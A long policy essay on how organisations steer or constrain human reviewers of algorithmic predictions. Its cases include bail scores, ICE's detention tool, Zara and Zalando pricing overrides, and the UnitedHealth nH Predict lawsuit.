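In the end the algorithm reports a chance of zero for almost everybody, which leaves the judge without the information and the designer without control over the judge's decisions. The model leaves out the judge's private information, so it cannot show what happens when the judge also knows something the designer would want her to use.

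### When altering a prediction can work

Cowgill and Stevenson set out the limits of their argument in their *Online Appendix to Algorithmic Social Engineering*. Their model assumes that the algorithm predicts better than the judge could alone, and that this advantage is balanced across groups of defendants. The second assumption may not hold for real scores, because nobody has reliable data on who commits crimes, so algorithms use arrests or convictions instead.

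Suppose 30% of people in each of two groups offend, but the police arrest two-thirds of the offenders in one group and one-third in the other. A score trained on arrests would put the groups' offending rates at 20% and 10%. A developer who corrects this error also changes the numbers, but makes them more accurate, so the change could help any judge, whatever her goals.

Altered predictions might also work if the algorithm changed what judges want. Cowgill and Stevenson knew of no research that measured this, and they think career judges probably have well-developed preferences. They also accept that the problem disappears if judges do not notice the manipulation, but they doubt it would stay hidden. Judges can discover it without analysing any data, by reading what advocates of a new algorithm say in public.

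The appendix distinguishes changing the recommendation from penalising the judge for ignoring it. A penalty changes her incentives but not what she knows, so it does not depend on fooling her.

### An honest prediction with a recommendation attached

A state can truthfully report a defendant's risk as 35% and still recommend release. The judge can see that the state accepts more risk than she would. She may disagree with the recommendation, but she has no reason to doubt the estimate. The recommendation can still affect her decision because it can reduce the blame she expects if things go wrong, as Albright found in Kentucky.

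McLaughlin and Spiess (2022, revised 2024) build a similar effect into a general model in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. Their reviewer learns something from a recommendation, but a mistake is worse for her personally if she made it by going against the recommendation. The reason might be blame, or it might be psychological, because people tend to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, and a recommendation can set the point from which they measure losses.

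In this model a judge detains a defendant when his risk is above

$$p = \frac{c_I}{c_I + c_{II} + \Delta}$$

where $c_I$ is the cost of jailing someone who would have behaved, $c_{II}$ is the cost of releasing someone who offends, and $\Delta$ is the extra cost of a mistaken release when the algorithm recommended detention. If $c_I$ is 3 and $c_{II}$ is 7, the threshold is 30% without a recommendation. A recommendation to detain with a $\Delta$ of 5 lowers it to 20%. She will now jail a man whom she puts at 25% after considering everything, including the recommendation, although she and the state both weigh the costs of the two mistakes in a way that favours his release.

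McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a reviewer's reluctance to disagree with a recommendation can only hurt the organisation when the two otherwise share a goal. The recommendation can even be worse than none if the reviewer knows much more than the algorithm but is so reluctant to disagree that she follows its weak advice. They also show that, when this reluctance is small and some technical conditions hold, the organisation should less often give the recommendation that reviewers follow too readily.

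### When to withhold a recommendation

Another solution is for the algorithm to make no recommendation in the least certain cases. Suppose it estimates a defendant's risk at 31%, just above the 30% threshold. Recommending "detain" would add very little information, but would make the judge much less willing to act on what she learned at the hearing. At 80%, the recommendation would do less damage, because she would rarely release such a defendant anyway.

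If withholding a recommendation has no downside of its own, some mix of giving and withholding recommendations always does at least as well as either the reviewer or the algorithm alone. McLaughlin and Spiess also consider reviewers who see a full risk score and read a recommendation into it. Withholding middling scores from these reviewers removes information, which would only do harm if the implied recommendation did not influence them. In their example, when the withheld range is small, the benefit of weakening that influence outweighs the loss of information.

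All this assumes that the judge and the state share the same goal. If they do not, McLaughlin and Spiess note, the pull may help the organisation. Suppose the judge is too lenient for the state. She gives mistaken detention a weight of 4 and mistaken release a weight of 6, so her threshold is 40% when the state wants 30%. An extra weight of about 3.3 on mistakenly releasing someone against advice lowers her threshold to 30%. An extra weight of 10 lowers it to 20%, which is too strict. So an organisation that wants to steer reviewers this way needs to know how far their goals differ from its own and how much they dislike going against advice.

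Their later paper, *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024; latest version November 2026), relies less on such details. It allows for a reviewer who does not share the designer's objective and assumes only that a recommendation never pushes her in the opposite direction. In an online experiment, participants each made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions using one of several recommendation algorithms. They did best with an algorithm designed on the assumption that people follow advice only when they are uncertain. With it, they outperformed both people without help and every algorithm alone. This is good evidence for advising people who are unsure, but participants in a hypothetical task had little reason to want something different from the employer.

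### A tool that stopped recommending release

The clearest field example of an organisation steering its staff through software comes from US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Since 2012 its officers have used a program called the Risk Classification Assessment when deciding whether to detain or release an immigrant. Koulish and Evans write in *Punishing with Impunity* that the government adopted the program to reduce detention by limiting it to people who might flee or were dangerous.

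On 5 June 2017 ICE changed the program so that it never recommended release. Previously it could recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor. After the change it also referred cases to supervisors two-thirds less often, and so recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compares decisions before and after the change and finds that releases, including release on bond, fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%.

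Officers overrode recommendations to detain only slightly more often than before, and supervisors became more likely to overrule them when they did.

The fall was steeper in New York. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU, 2020) published a court declaration with figures for the city's field office. From January 2013 to 5 June 2017, about 16% of cases ended in release and another 13% in a bond. From then until September 2019, the office released 109 of 6,788 people, under 2%, and set four bonds. This before-and-after comparison may also reflect other policy changes. But the plaintiffs in a lawsuit against ICE, reported by The Intercept (2020), argued that the share of people released should have risen, because more of the people ICE was arresting met its stated criteria for release.

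ICE modified the tool to conform to President Trump's policies, according to a Reuters report relayed by Above the Law (2018). A spokesman confirmed that the agency had removed the "release" recommendation and noted that staff could override the tool. Hausman's article came out in February 2025, so it does not show how officers have used the tool since then.

So the steering worked, but it is hard to say how much of the effect came from the new recommendations. ICE also changed the scores for flight risk, and Hausman could not separate the effects of the two changes. Some officers may have detained people because they believed the higher scores.

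The recommendation carried little information once nearly everyone got the same one. An officer who treated it purely as evidence should have given it less weight, but officers overrode it about as rarely as before. They may have taken it as an instruction, especially since their supervisors were reversing more releases, or not noticed that it had become less informative.

ICE was also pushing its officers in a direction they already favoured. Before the change, they had overridden well over half of the recommendations to release and almost none of the recommendations to detain. The same program had therefore done little to steer them towards release. Unlike judges, who are independent, the officers also answer to supervisors. An agency that wanted its officers to be more lenient than they were inclined to be should not expect a software change to work nearly as well.

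### Informing, setting a default and deceiving

A useful test of any such change is whether it would still work if the reviewer knew exactly what the organisation had done. Correcting a score for uneven policing would, because it gives her better information. An open recommendation would too, because it changes the default and how hard it is to depart from, whether or not she agrees with it. Taking 10 points off the score would not, because it depends on her having a false belief.

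A method can pass this test and still manipulate the reviewer. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies a sender who decides what information to reveal. In the paper's example, a judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, a prosecutor wants convictions, and both know that 30% of defendants are guilty.

Suppose 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty, and the prosecutor commits to an investigation that flags all 30 of them and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of those flagged are guilty, so the judge does as well by convicting as by acquitting. If she convicts in such cases, the prosecutor gets 60 convictions per 100 defendants without lying to her.

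A designer can do the same with risk scores. In the bail example, the algorithm could replace the full scores with a single label, "40% or lower", which would cover the groups at 20% and 35%. The judge knows what the label means and works out that the average risk behind it is 27.5%, so she releases both groups. With the full scores, she would have released only one. But she can no longer tell the two groups apart, and she may decide that such a vague label is not worth reading, as many of Pennsylvania's judges did after the state stopped showing them the score.

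ICE's change is hard to classify because it looked different to officers than to everyone else. Officers could see that the tool no longer recommended release, so for them the recommendation worked more like a default or an order. To anyone else, a program called a risk assessment appeared to be assessing risk. Evans and Koulish (2020), who were the first to publish the tool's method, argue in *Manipulating Risk* that political preferences drove its recommendations, although these were presented as based on flight risk and danger.

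Xu and Dean call it "accountability laundering" when a designer secretly gets the decisions it wants while the reviewer remains officially responsible for them. ICE did not keep its change secret for long, but its spokesman still pointed to the officers' power to override. Hausman suggests that agencies should make such changes as openly as any other policy change. People could have challenged a written order to stop releases from the day it appeared, whereas the New York lawsuit came more than two and a half years after the software changed.

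## Limiting, rewarding and informing reviewers

An organisation that wants its reviewers to decide differently can report its predictions honestly and influence them openly. It can restrict what reviewers may decide, pay them for the results it wants, make them account for their overrides, or explain its goals to them.

### How much freedom to allow

Economists call the first of these options the delegation problem. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (2025), an annotated reading list, traces it to work by Bengt Holmström published between 1978 and 1984. A principal needs a decision that depends on something only the agent can see. In the basic problem no money changes hands, so the principal can only set a list of permitted decisions from which the agent chooses. Holmström worked out when the best list is an unbroken range, and showed that the agent should get more freedom as her preferences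 come closer to the principal's.

Suppose each client of an employment office needs between 0 and 100 hours of coaching, with every number equally likely, and only the caseworker can tell how many. The office wants to give clients exactly the hours they need, and its loss is the square of the error. The caseworker wants to give everyone some extra hours.

| Extra hours she wants to give | Best rule for the office | Average loss if she chooses freely | Average loss under the best rule | Average loss if everyone gets 50 hours |
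|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Any number up to 90 | 100 | 87 | 833 |
| 40 | Any number up to 60 | 1,600 | 747 | 833 |
| 50 | 50 hours for everyone | 2,500 | 833 | 833 |

A limit prevents the caseworker from using some of what she knows. A client who needs 100 hours gets 90 under the first rule and 60 under the second, although the caseworker knows that both amounts are too low.

The right amount of freedom for a caseworker also depends on how well the office can predict a client's needs without her. Suppose an algorithm can tell that a client needs between 40 and 60 hours, and the caseworker would add only 10 hours to what each client needs. Giving everyone in that group 50 hours produces an average loss of 33, while letting her choose freely produces a loss of 100, so she should have no choice. An organisation that improves its algorithm therefore has reason to tighten its limits even if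 its reviewers' goals stay the same.

These calculations assume that the office knows how clients' needs are distributed. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) drops that assumption. If the principal knows only the range of possible needs and the rule does not use chance, the choice is between giving the agent full freedom and fixing the decision. A rule that uses chance does better. It sets a default, lets the agent depart from it only some of the time, and limits how much freedom she has when she does. A cap on the share of overrides limits how often reviewers depart from the default but not how much damage each departure can do, as with the 20 course places. But a court could hardly adopt a rule under which chance decides which defendants a judge may release.

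### A floor under the average score

Hoffman and colleagues compared hiring managers' complete freedom with no freedom at all. Frankel (2021), in *Selecting Applicants*, looked for the best rule in between. In his model, a firm hires a fixed number of people from a large pool. Everyone's test score is public. The manager also interviews the applicants, and her opinion of each one mixes real information about quality with personal liking. From her, the firm learns only whom she wants to hire, so it cannot separate the two.

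Under some conditions, the best rule lets the manager hire anyone she likes as long as her hires' average test score reaches a floor. With a floor of 70, she can hire someone who scored 60 if she also hires someone who scored 80. The further a hire falls below the floor, the more her other hires' scores must make up for it, so she has to save exceptions for the people she feels most strongly about.

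Suppose she must hire three of these five applicants:

| Applicant | Test score | Quality, as the interview reveals it | Value to the manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 80 | 80 |
| B | 78 | 74 | 74 |
| C | 74 | 70 | 70 |
| D | 60 | 84 | 84 |
| E | 45 | 50 | 90 |

D is much better than the test suggests, and E is a weak candidate whom the manager happens to like. The outcome depends on the rule:

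| Rule | Hired | Average test score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores only | A, B, C | 79 | 75 |
| Free choice | A, D, E | 63 | 71 |
| At most one override | A, B, E | 69 | 68 |
| Average score of at least 70 | A, B, D | 74 | 79 |

The cap on overrides gives the worst result, because the manager uses her single exception to hire E. The floor rules out E but still allows D. This depends on the numbers, though. If E had scored two points more, the manager could have hired E with A and B and met the floor exactly.

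How high the floor should be depends on how much of the manager's enthusiasm is information. Frankel's main case assumes that quality, test errors and personal likings all follow bell curves. If a manager rates one of two applicants with the same test score a point higher, the firm should expect that applicant to be better by only

$$\frac{\eta}{\eta + \sigma_B^2}$$

points. Here $\eta$ measures how much her interviews tell her, as the variance of her estimates of quality among people with the same score, and $\sigma_B^2$ is the variance of her likings. If $\eta$ is 4 and $\sigma_B^2$ is 1, the firm should count 0.8 of each point. If $\sigma_B^2$ is 12, it should count a quarter. A more biased or less informed manager should therefore face a higher floor.

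A firm may not know how biased its managers are. In the 2019 manuscript, Frankel found conditions under which a single floor still works best for all of them. Managers with weak biases and little private information mostly follow the test anyway and end up above the floor, so it restricts only the others, who include the most biased managers but also the best-informed. Frankel also simulated pools of 12 to 96 applicants, a third of whom were hired. The floor achieved a large share of the best possible result and did better than setting separate hiring rates for different bands of scores.

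The same idea would help the employment office with 20 course places. The algorithm's first choices gain an average of 20 percentage points from the course. The caseworkers lower that average to 13.75 by moving five places from the people with the best prospects to the neediest. If the average had to be at least 18.75, the caseworkers could still give five places to the neediest, but they would have to take them from the group that gains 10 points. The office would then lose a quarter of a job instead of one and a quarter.

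The rule suits a manager who chooses many people at once. A judge sees defendants one at a time, and a limit on the average risk of the people she releases each month would make one defendant's freedom depend on who else the police had arrested. The rule also fails if the reviewer supplies the facts behind the score, as the European bank's loan officers did. In Frankel's model, the manager learns about applicants without effort, so the model cannot show whether a restricted manager would still interview carefully.

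### Giving the AI or the reviewer the last word

Athey and colleagues ask who should have the final decision when an AI's choices are closer to the organisation's goal than a person's, but the person has to work to find out which option is best. The person has less reason to do that work if the AI may replace their decision.

Suppose a caseworker can interview a client to find out which programme would suit him. The effort of interviewing is a loss of 2 to her, and she gains 3 if her preferred programme goes ahead. In seven cases out of ten she prefers the best programme for the office, which is worth 10 to the office. In the other three she prefers one worth 4, so her choices are worth 8.2 on average. When the AI reaches an answer, it always picks the programme worth 10. When it doesn't, the office uses the caseworker's choice if she has done the interview, and otherwise gets nothing. She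 must decide whether to interview before she knows if the AI will have an answer.

| Who decides | How often the AI reaches an answer | Caseworker's expected gain from an interview | Does she interview? | Value to the office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | Not used | 3.0 | Yes | 8.2 |
| AI first | 30% | 2.1 | Yes | 8.7 |
| AI first | 60% | 1.2 | No | 6.0 |
| AI first | 90% | 0.3 | No | 9.0 |

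With the 60% AI, the office should leave the decision to the caseworker, even though she sometimes picks a programme that doesn't suit the office's goals. The office would do even better with the 30% AI, which answers so rarely that she keeps interviewing. Athey and colleagues similarly conclude that an organisation that needs its staff's effort is more likely to give them authority and to spend less on making the AI reliable, and that it may even adopt a biased AI.

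Authority becomes a worse reward as goals diverge. If the caseworker agreed with the office in only two cases out of ten, her choices would be worth 5.2 on average, and the office would prefer the 60% AI without her. Authority also motivates only people who care about the decision. A benefits officer who wants to clear her queue gains nothing from making the final decision, and will approve whatever she is given. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* is a theoretical paper, so it does not show how many reviewers care about the decision.

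### Paying for the result

One remedy is to pay reviewers for achieving the organisation's goals. The European bank's loan officers earned bonuses for lending and lost nothing when customers defaulted, so a bonus that depended on repayment should have reduced the manipulation. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at a large retailer, reports that managers' changes to forecasts can harm performance when the managers are influenced by misaligned incentives or pressure from stakeholders.

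But managers paid for the right outcome may still override a tool designed to achieve it. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) studied clearance sales at the fashion chain Zara from late 2010 to 2013. Each week a tool recommended price cuts to maximise revenue, and a manager for each country set the final prices. A pilot had raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Managers' incentive pay was proportional to revenue, so Zara expected them to follow the tool.

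In the first of these sales, managers in countries where Zara owned the shops followed 61% of the recommendations, and those in franchise countries followed 46%. When managers departed from the tool's recommendations, they usually cut prices too much. The tool recommended no cut in half of all cases, while the median cut that managers chose was 20%.

The managers were still following their old routine of cutting the price of anything that would not otherwise sell out by the end of the sale. Each extra week that a group of clothes would take to sell out made an override about 1 percentage point more likely. But leaving some stock unsold can bring in more revenue than clearing the shelves. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca conclude that the managers overrode the tool out of habit and because unsold stock was visible, not because the tool conflicted with their incentives. If so, the managers wanted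 the revenue but misjudged how to get it, and paying them more for revenue would not have taught them how.

Outcome pay can also be expensive. Suppose a caseworker dislikes sending a reluctant client on a course as much as she would dislike losing €20, and the course raises his chance of finding work by 10 percentage points. She will send him only if the bonus for each client who finds work is more than €200. As with pay for correct decisions, the office also pays for results it would have got anyway. If 50 of her clients would find work without her help, she would still receive over €10,000 in bonuses for them. She also has a reason to spend her time on clients who are already close to getting a job. For judges, outcome pay would threaten the independence their role requires.

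### Written reasons and audits

Many organisations ask reviewers to give a reason when they override the algorithm. The extra work discourages overrides, and the reasons may show what the reviewer was trying to do.

The extra work of writing reasons discourages useful overrides as well as harmful ones. If a reason takes ten minutes to write, a caseworker will override only when she cares enough to spend that time. She will stop acting on mild hunches, some of which come from useful private information, but will still act on strong convictions, including prejudices. Asking for reasons only when reviewers disagree with the algorithm also makes it relatively easier to agree without checking. Asking for reasons in a random sample of cases where they agree would reduce this effect.

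A reviewer's reasons are useful evidence only if somebody can check them. A supervisor can confirm that "the client does not speak enough German for this course", but "not suitable" could hide any motive, and Kentucky's judges only had to write "flight risk". Tschiatschek and colleagues recommend setting clear limits on what reviewers may do, and carefully examining the reasons when a reviewer overrides often. But good and bad bail judges overrode about equally often, so checking only the frequent overriders would miss many of the people whose decisions do harm. A random sample of everybody's decisions would be a better basis for an audit. The EDPS includes both auditing and sampling among its practical measures. It also lists the belief that human overseers will have "fitting intentions" among the flawed assumptions about oversight.

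An audit also needs to establish what would have happened without the override. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) describes how a car parts retailer tested this. Its tool flagged products that particular shops should stop stocking, and its merchants could decide to keep them. For each product, the retailer followed the tool in a randomly chosen 15% of the shops concerned and the merchant's decision in the rest.

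The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They increased it for products whose sales were still growing but reduced it for mature and declining products. New products have short sales histories, so the tool had less data to use and the merchants' knowledge was more useful. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* summarises research that found the same pattern in forecasting, where managers' overrides helped when there was little historical data or conditions were very uncertain.

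The experiment measured the cost of the overrides but not the motive for them. A merchant who kept an old product to avoid complaints from a loyal customer would have left the same record as one who overestimated its sales. The retailer could still calculate what each kind of override cost and limit the costly kind. Courts cannot copy the design, because it would mean jailing people at random against a judge's decision, so researchers have to rely on chance differences in which judge gets which case.

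Approval by a second person is a weaker check. At Zalando, a large European online fashion shop, category managers propose discounts that differ from the algorithm's, and pricing managers must approve them. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) explain in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* that the pricing managers approve or reject batches that can contain thousands of products. They check whether the overall level of discounts fits the country's budget and do not consider individual prices. A category manager who favoured a few products for her own reasons would have little trouble getting their discounts approved.

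### Freedom for some reviewers or some cases

Once an organisation has audited its overrides, it might leave discretion only to the reviewers who override accurately, but they are hard to identify. Suppose that an ordinary caseworker's overrides turn out better than the recommendation half the time and a gifted caseworker's 60% of the time, and that the office leaves discretion to anyone who was right in at least 30 of her last 50 overrides. About one in ten of the ordinary caseworkers would pass by luck, and more than four in ten of the gifted ones would fail. If only one caseworker in ten is gifted, most of those who pass would be ordinary.

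The outcomes of a few hundred overrides would separate the two groups much better, but most caseworkers would take years to make that many. A reviewer who knows about the test can also improve her record by overriding only in easy cases, and not when she understands a client's prospects but cannot prove them. If a caseworker is not allowed to override, an office in Europe would have to pass her cases to a colleague who is, so that a human still makes the decision.

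Sorting overrides instead of reviewers avoids some of these problems, because an organisation can pool the evidence from all reviewers. Zalando did this in two experiments. Its algorithm sets prices by default, and managers' interventions covered about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue. For each intervention, the company used its algorithm to predict the difference in profit margin between the manager's price and the algorithm's price.

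The first experiment covered 32,000 products in 12 countries and included only interventions that this measure rated as poor. Blocking a random selection of them significantly raised profits, and the worst-rated interventions were the most harmful. The second experiment covered 650,000 products in eight countries. Blocking every intervention reduced revenue and had no significant effect on profits, which suggests that the good and bad interventions roughly cancelled out. The interventions with good ratings raised profits. Blocking the poorly rated ones again seemed to raise profits, but this time the difference could be due to chance.

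It is surprising that this worked, because the company used the algorithm's own forecasts to judge the people who disagreed with it. Such a measure must penalise some managers who know about a trend that the forecasts have missed, but the results show that it still separated helpful interventions from harmful ones on average. However, Zalando's managers were supposed to maximise profits, and many of their mistakes probably came from setting one discount for all countries to save work. If an agency disagreed with its caseworkers about what a good result was, it could rate their overrides this way only by its own standard. That would be enough to protect the agency's goal, but the caseworkers would reasonably feel that the disagreement had been decided against them without being discussed.

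An organisation can also build an algorithm from its reviewers' own decisions. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer, in *Automating the B2B Salesperson*, trained a model on each salesperson's past prices at an aluminium retailer, and showed the salespeople the prices their own models would charge. Profits on the quotes concerned rose by 11% compared with a control group, even though the models lacked some of the salespeople's knowledge. The researchers attribute the models' advantage to their consistency, since biases that vary over time affect a person's pricing. A reviewer may accept advice like this more readily because it reflects her own judgement. But a model that copies her decisions also copies her goals, so if she is biased, its advice would make her decisions more consistently biased.

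### Explaining more than the model

All these measures assume that reviewers know what the organisation wants. Tschiatschek and colleagues argue that they often don't, because the explanations that come with an algorithm cover only part of what a reviewer needs to know. They distinguish four layers, which might look like this in an employment office:

| Layer | Example of an explanation |
|---|---|
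| The prediction | "He has a 40% chance of finding work, mainly because he has been unemployed for two years." |
| The recommendation | "We recommend the course because it would raise his chance by 10 points." |
| The effect of reviewers | "Last month caseworkers moved five of the 20 places, and one fewer person found work." |
| The effect on society | "If this continues, we expect long-term unemployment among women to fall over five years." |

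The most common tools for explaining algorithms are LIME, which approximates a complicated model with a simple one around a single case, and SHAP, which divides a prediction into contributions from each fact about the person. Both describe how the algorithm got from its inputs to its output. They cannot explain what the organisation values or what happens after a reviewer gets involved, because the algorithm contains neither. Tschiatschek and colleagues also cite an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021) in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, whether or not those recommendations were correct.

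A caseworker needs the third layer even if she can predict perfectly who will find a job with training and who will find one without it. If the office wants as many people in work as possible, she should train those who will find a job only with training. If it also wants to encourage certain groups to improve their qualifications, she should train some others too. She cannot learn from the predictions which goals the office has. The organisation also needs the third layer, because it cannot choose a suitable algorithm without knowing how its reviewers will respond to it.

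The fourth layer is harder to provide because it requires a forecast of how society will change, which depends on reviewers' future decisions and on events such as a change in the law. Tschiatschek and colleagues accept that such forecasts are uncertain and say that explanations should make this clear. More simply, they suggest showing reviewers running totals of everyone's decisions. This would have alerted the city and rural employment offices that together favoured men without knowing it.

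Zara's experience gives some evidence on whether information changes behaviour. In 2011 the company added a revenue score to the tool's display, so that managers could see how they were doing on the measure that the tool maximised. This had no significant effect on how often they followed its recommendations. In 2012 Zara added each manager's own score from the same week of the previous year. The share of recommendations that franchise managers followed then rose by about 9.5 percentage points, relative to managers of Zara's own shops. It rose by 15 points among the quarter who had followed the tool least, and fell by 5 among the quarter who had followed it most. Some of that pattern would occur anyway, because people with unusually high or low figures in one period tend to be closer to average in the next.

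Zara made each change everywhere at the same time, so the estimate assumes that franchise managers and the others would otherwise have changed in the same way. The result still suggests that stating a goal may do little until reviewers can compare their results with something. But these managers already earned more when revenue rose, and the new display showed them how well they were pursuing a goal they had accepted.

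A reviewer who rejects the organisation's goal may still change her decisions if part of the disagreement rests on a mistake. The caseworkers who took course places from the people with the best prospects believed that those people would find work anyway. If the office tells them that the course raises these people's chances of finding work by 30 percentage points and the next group's by only 10, they may take the five places from the second group instead. They would still be helping the neediest, but would set back the office's goal much less.

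Caseworkers who think it wrong to spend public money on people with good prospects would not change their minds because of those figures. A full explanation could even make them more effective opponents, because they would learn which recommendations serve the purpose they object to. Most of the Swiss caseworkers had different priorities from those in the law, and reading it to them again would probably have persuaded few of them.

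Tschiatschek and colleagues suggest that an organisation could infer a reviewer's values from her past decisions, compare them with its own, and use the result to instruct her better. This could identify a caseworker who has misunderstood the policy. But the same decisions can come from unusual values or from wrong predictions, a problem Rambachan also faced with bail judges. A conversation with the caseworker might settle the question faster, provided she can admit to disagreeing without losing her discretion.

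## Whose goals should decide

An organisation that restricts, pays or retrains its reviewers assumes that its own goal ought to prevail. The argument for that assumption has three premises:

1. The organisation has the authority to set the goal.
2. The algorithm expresses that goal.
3. The reviewer has no mandate to set a different one.

If all three hold, a reviewer should override the algorithm only to correct factual errors. For example, a caseworker may cancel a place on a language course because she has discovered that the client already speaks fluent German, but not because she thinks the money should go to someone needier.

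### The case for deference

The argument for following the organisation's goals is strongest when the organisation is part of an elected government. Voters choose a legislature, the legislature decides what unemployment benefits are for, and a ministry turns that decision into instructions for employment offices. Voters who dislike the result can remove the government at the next election, but they cannot remove a caseworker and rarely find out what she decided. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, explains that official discretion makes people uneasy because it relies on the judgement and morality of unelected individuals, and so risks biased or arbitrary treatment.

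Equal treatment is another reason to defer to the organisation. The Swiss caseworkers disagreed about their main goal for low-skilled clients. If each acts on her own view, two people with the same history get different help because they have different caseworkers. Individual reviewers also cannot achieve some goals alone. For example, the two employment offices each treated men and women alike but together favoured men.

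Reviewers' consciences differ, so people who favour letting reviewers follow their consciences may oppose some of the resulting decisions. Virginia's judges used this freedom to spare young offenders, but immigration officers at ICE used it to detain people whom their program recommended releasing.

A reviewer who defers in this sense can still use what she learns in an interview, and she can object to the policy through her supervisor, her union or the press. But she may not settle the disagreement herself through her decisions on individual cases.

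The argument is weaker when the goal is unclear. Green, drawing partly on Lipsky, argues that officials need discretion to balance conflicting aims in particular cases. A legislature that tells employment offices to place people both quickly and well has not said which matters more. A caseworker who chooses between the two is filling a gap in the policy, so it is hard to say that she is defying it.

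### Predicted stays at UnitedHealth

A private company gets its authority to set goals from the law and its contracts, which also limit that authority. Those limits have been the central issue in a dispute over an American health insurer's software.

naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, manages care after a hospital stay for members of Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide public health benefits. Its tool, nH Predict, compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how long the patient will stay in a nursing facility. In November 2023 the health news site STAT reported that UnitedHealth had pressed its medical staff to cut off payments in step with the algorithm's calculations, as KFF Health News' *Care Denials By UnitedHealth Were Driven By Algorithms, Staff Allege* summarised. STAT's own account of its reporting, in the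 Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, adds that the company set an overall target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted days, and that employees who strayed from the predictions risked losing their jobs.

A target of 1% leaves reviewers very little room to depart from the predictions. Suppose a member of staff has 20 patients with predicted stays of 17 days each, or 340 days in all, and the target applies to her total. She may go over by 3.4 days. If one patient gets an infection and stays ten days longer, she has to cut 6.6 days from the other 19 patients' stays to meet the target, whatever their condition. Under the argument for deference, a reviewer may act on facts such as an infection, so a target like this would punish even a reviewer who shared the company's goals.

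Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, a newsletter article critical of insurers, UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of his rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The complaint alleges that about 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Those few probably have stronger cases than the rest, so the 90% can't be used as the tool's error rate, though many people have quoted it that way.

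The company denies that the tool decides anything. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a planning aid that helps staff arrange care, such as home care, before a patient is discharged. About 2,000 care coordinators, all nurses, therapists or other licensed professionals, can approve coverage but cannot deny it. When a coordinator is unsure whether care is medically necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 physicians. Only these physicians can deny coverage on medical grounds, and the company says they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the tool. A spokesperson for Optum, UnitedHealth's health services business, made the same denial in Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

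The company also says that coordinators use the tool to help set the dates on which they review a patient's stay, though the coordinators decide the final schedule. A physician could therefore decide independently, but on a day that the prediction had helped to choose. If coordinators were under pressure to meet a length-of-stay target, they would have a reason to refer patients to a physician as soon as the predicted days ran out. The court has not yet weighed the evidence on whether that happened.

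UnitedHealth has a better case for setting the goals than its critics usually allow. Its lawyers argue that Congress created private Medicare plans partly to control costs, and that the regulator expects them to reduce unnecessary care. Saving money is therefore a legitimate aim, but the company may pursue it only within Medicare's coverage rules and its own promises to members. In February 2025 a federal judge, John Tunheim, dismissed most of the claims against the company because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two contract claims continue, over whether UnitedHealth followed its written statement that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The case is therefore about who made the decisions, and the court will not rule on whether each denial was medically right.

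In March 2026, magistrate judge Shannon Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works and whether its makers designed it to replace physicians' decisions (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The company must also disclose how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who make recommendations on care, and what savings it expected from buying naviHealth. It does not have to disclose the source code or data. Elkins noted a 2024 Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and the tool. She deferred the question of whether the tool makes coverage decisions.

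No court has ruled on the merits or certified the case as a class action. Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to request certification and set a trial-ready date of 6 December 2027. Both dates may slip, because in September Elkins gave the plaintiffs' experts another month and asked the parties to propose new dates for the rest of the schedule (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026). UnitedHealth Group's latest formal answer, *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), denies nearly all the allegations.

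### When a government lacks the authority

Winning an election does not entitle a government to give its staff any instruction it likes. From 2016 to 2019 Australia ran a debt recovery system known as Robodebt, which compared the income that welfare recipients had reported with their tax records and issued debt notices when the two differed. The EDPS reports that employees were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without proper review, partly because performance targets rewarded the number issued. In 2023 a royal commission concluded that the scheme was neither fair nor legal. Staff who deferred to the system were therefore helping the government pursue its goal in a way the law did not allow. Clerks could hardly have settled the legal question alone, but they could have noticed errors in particular notices, and the targets discouraged them from looking.

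It can also be unclear who speaks for the organisation. Poland's employment service used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. The national rules allowed advisers to change a category, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or banned such changes because they feared scrutiny from above. Advisers under these managers could not both obey them and follow the national rules.

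### What a score leaves out

Even an organisation entitled to set its goal has to turn it into something a computer can calculate, usually by choosing one measurable outcome, known as a proxy, to stand in for it. nH Predict estimates length of stay from the stays of past patients, which is different from how long a patient needs to stay. If insurers cut some of those earlier stays short, the estimates will be too short as well.

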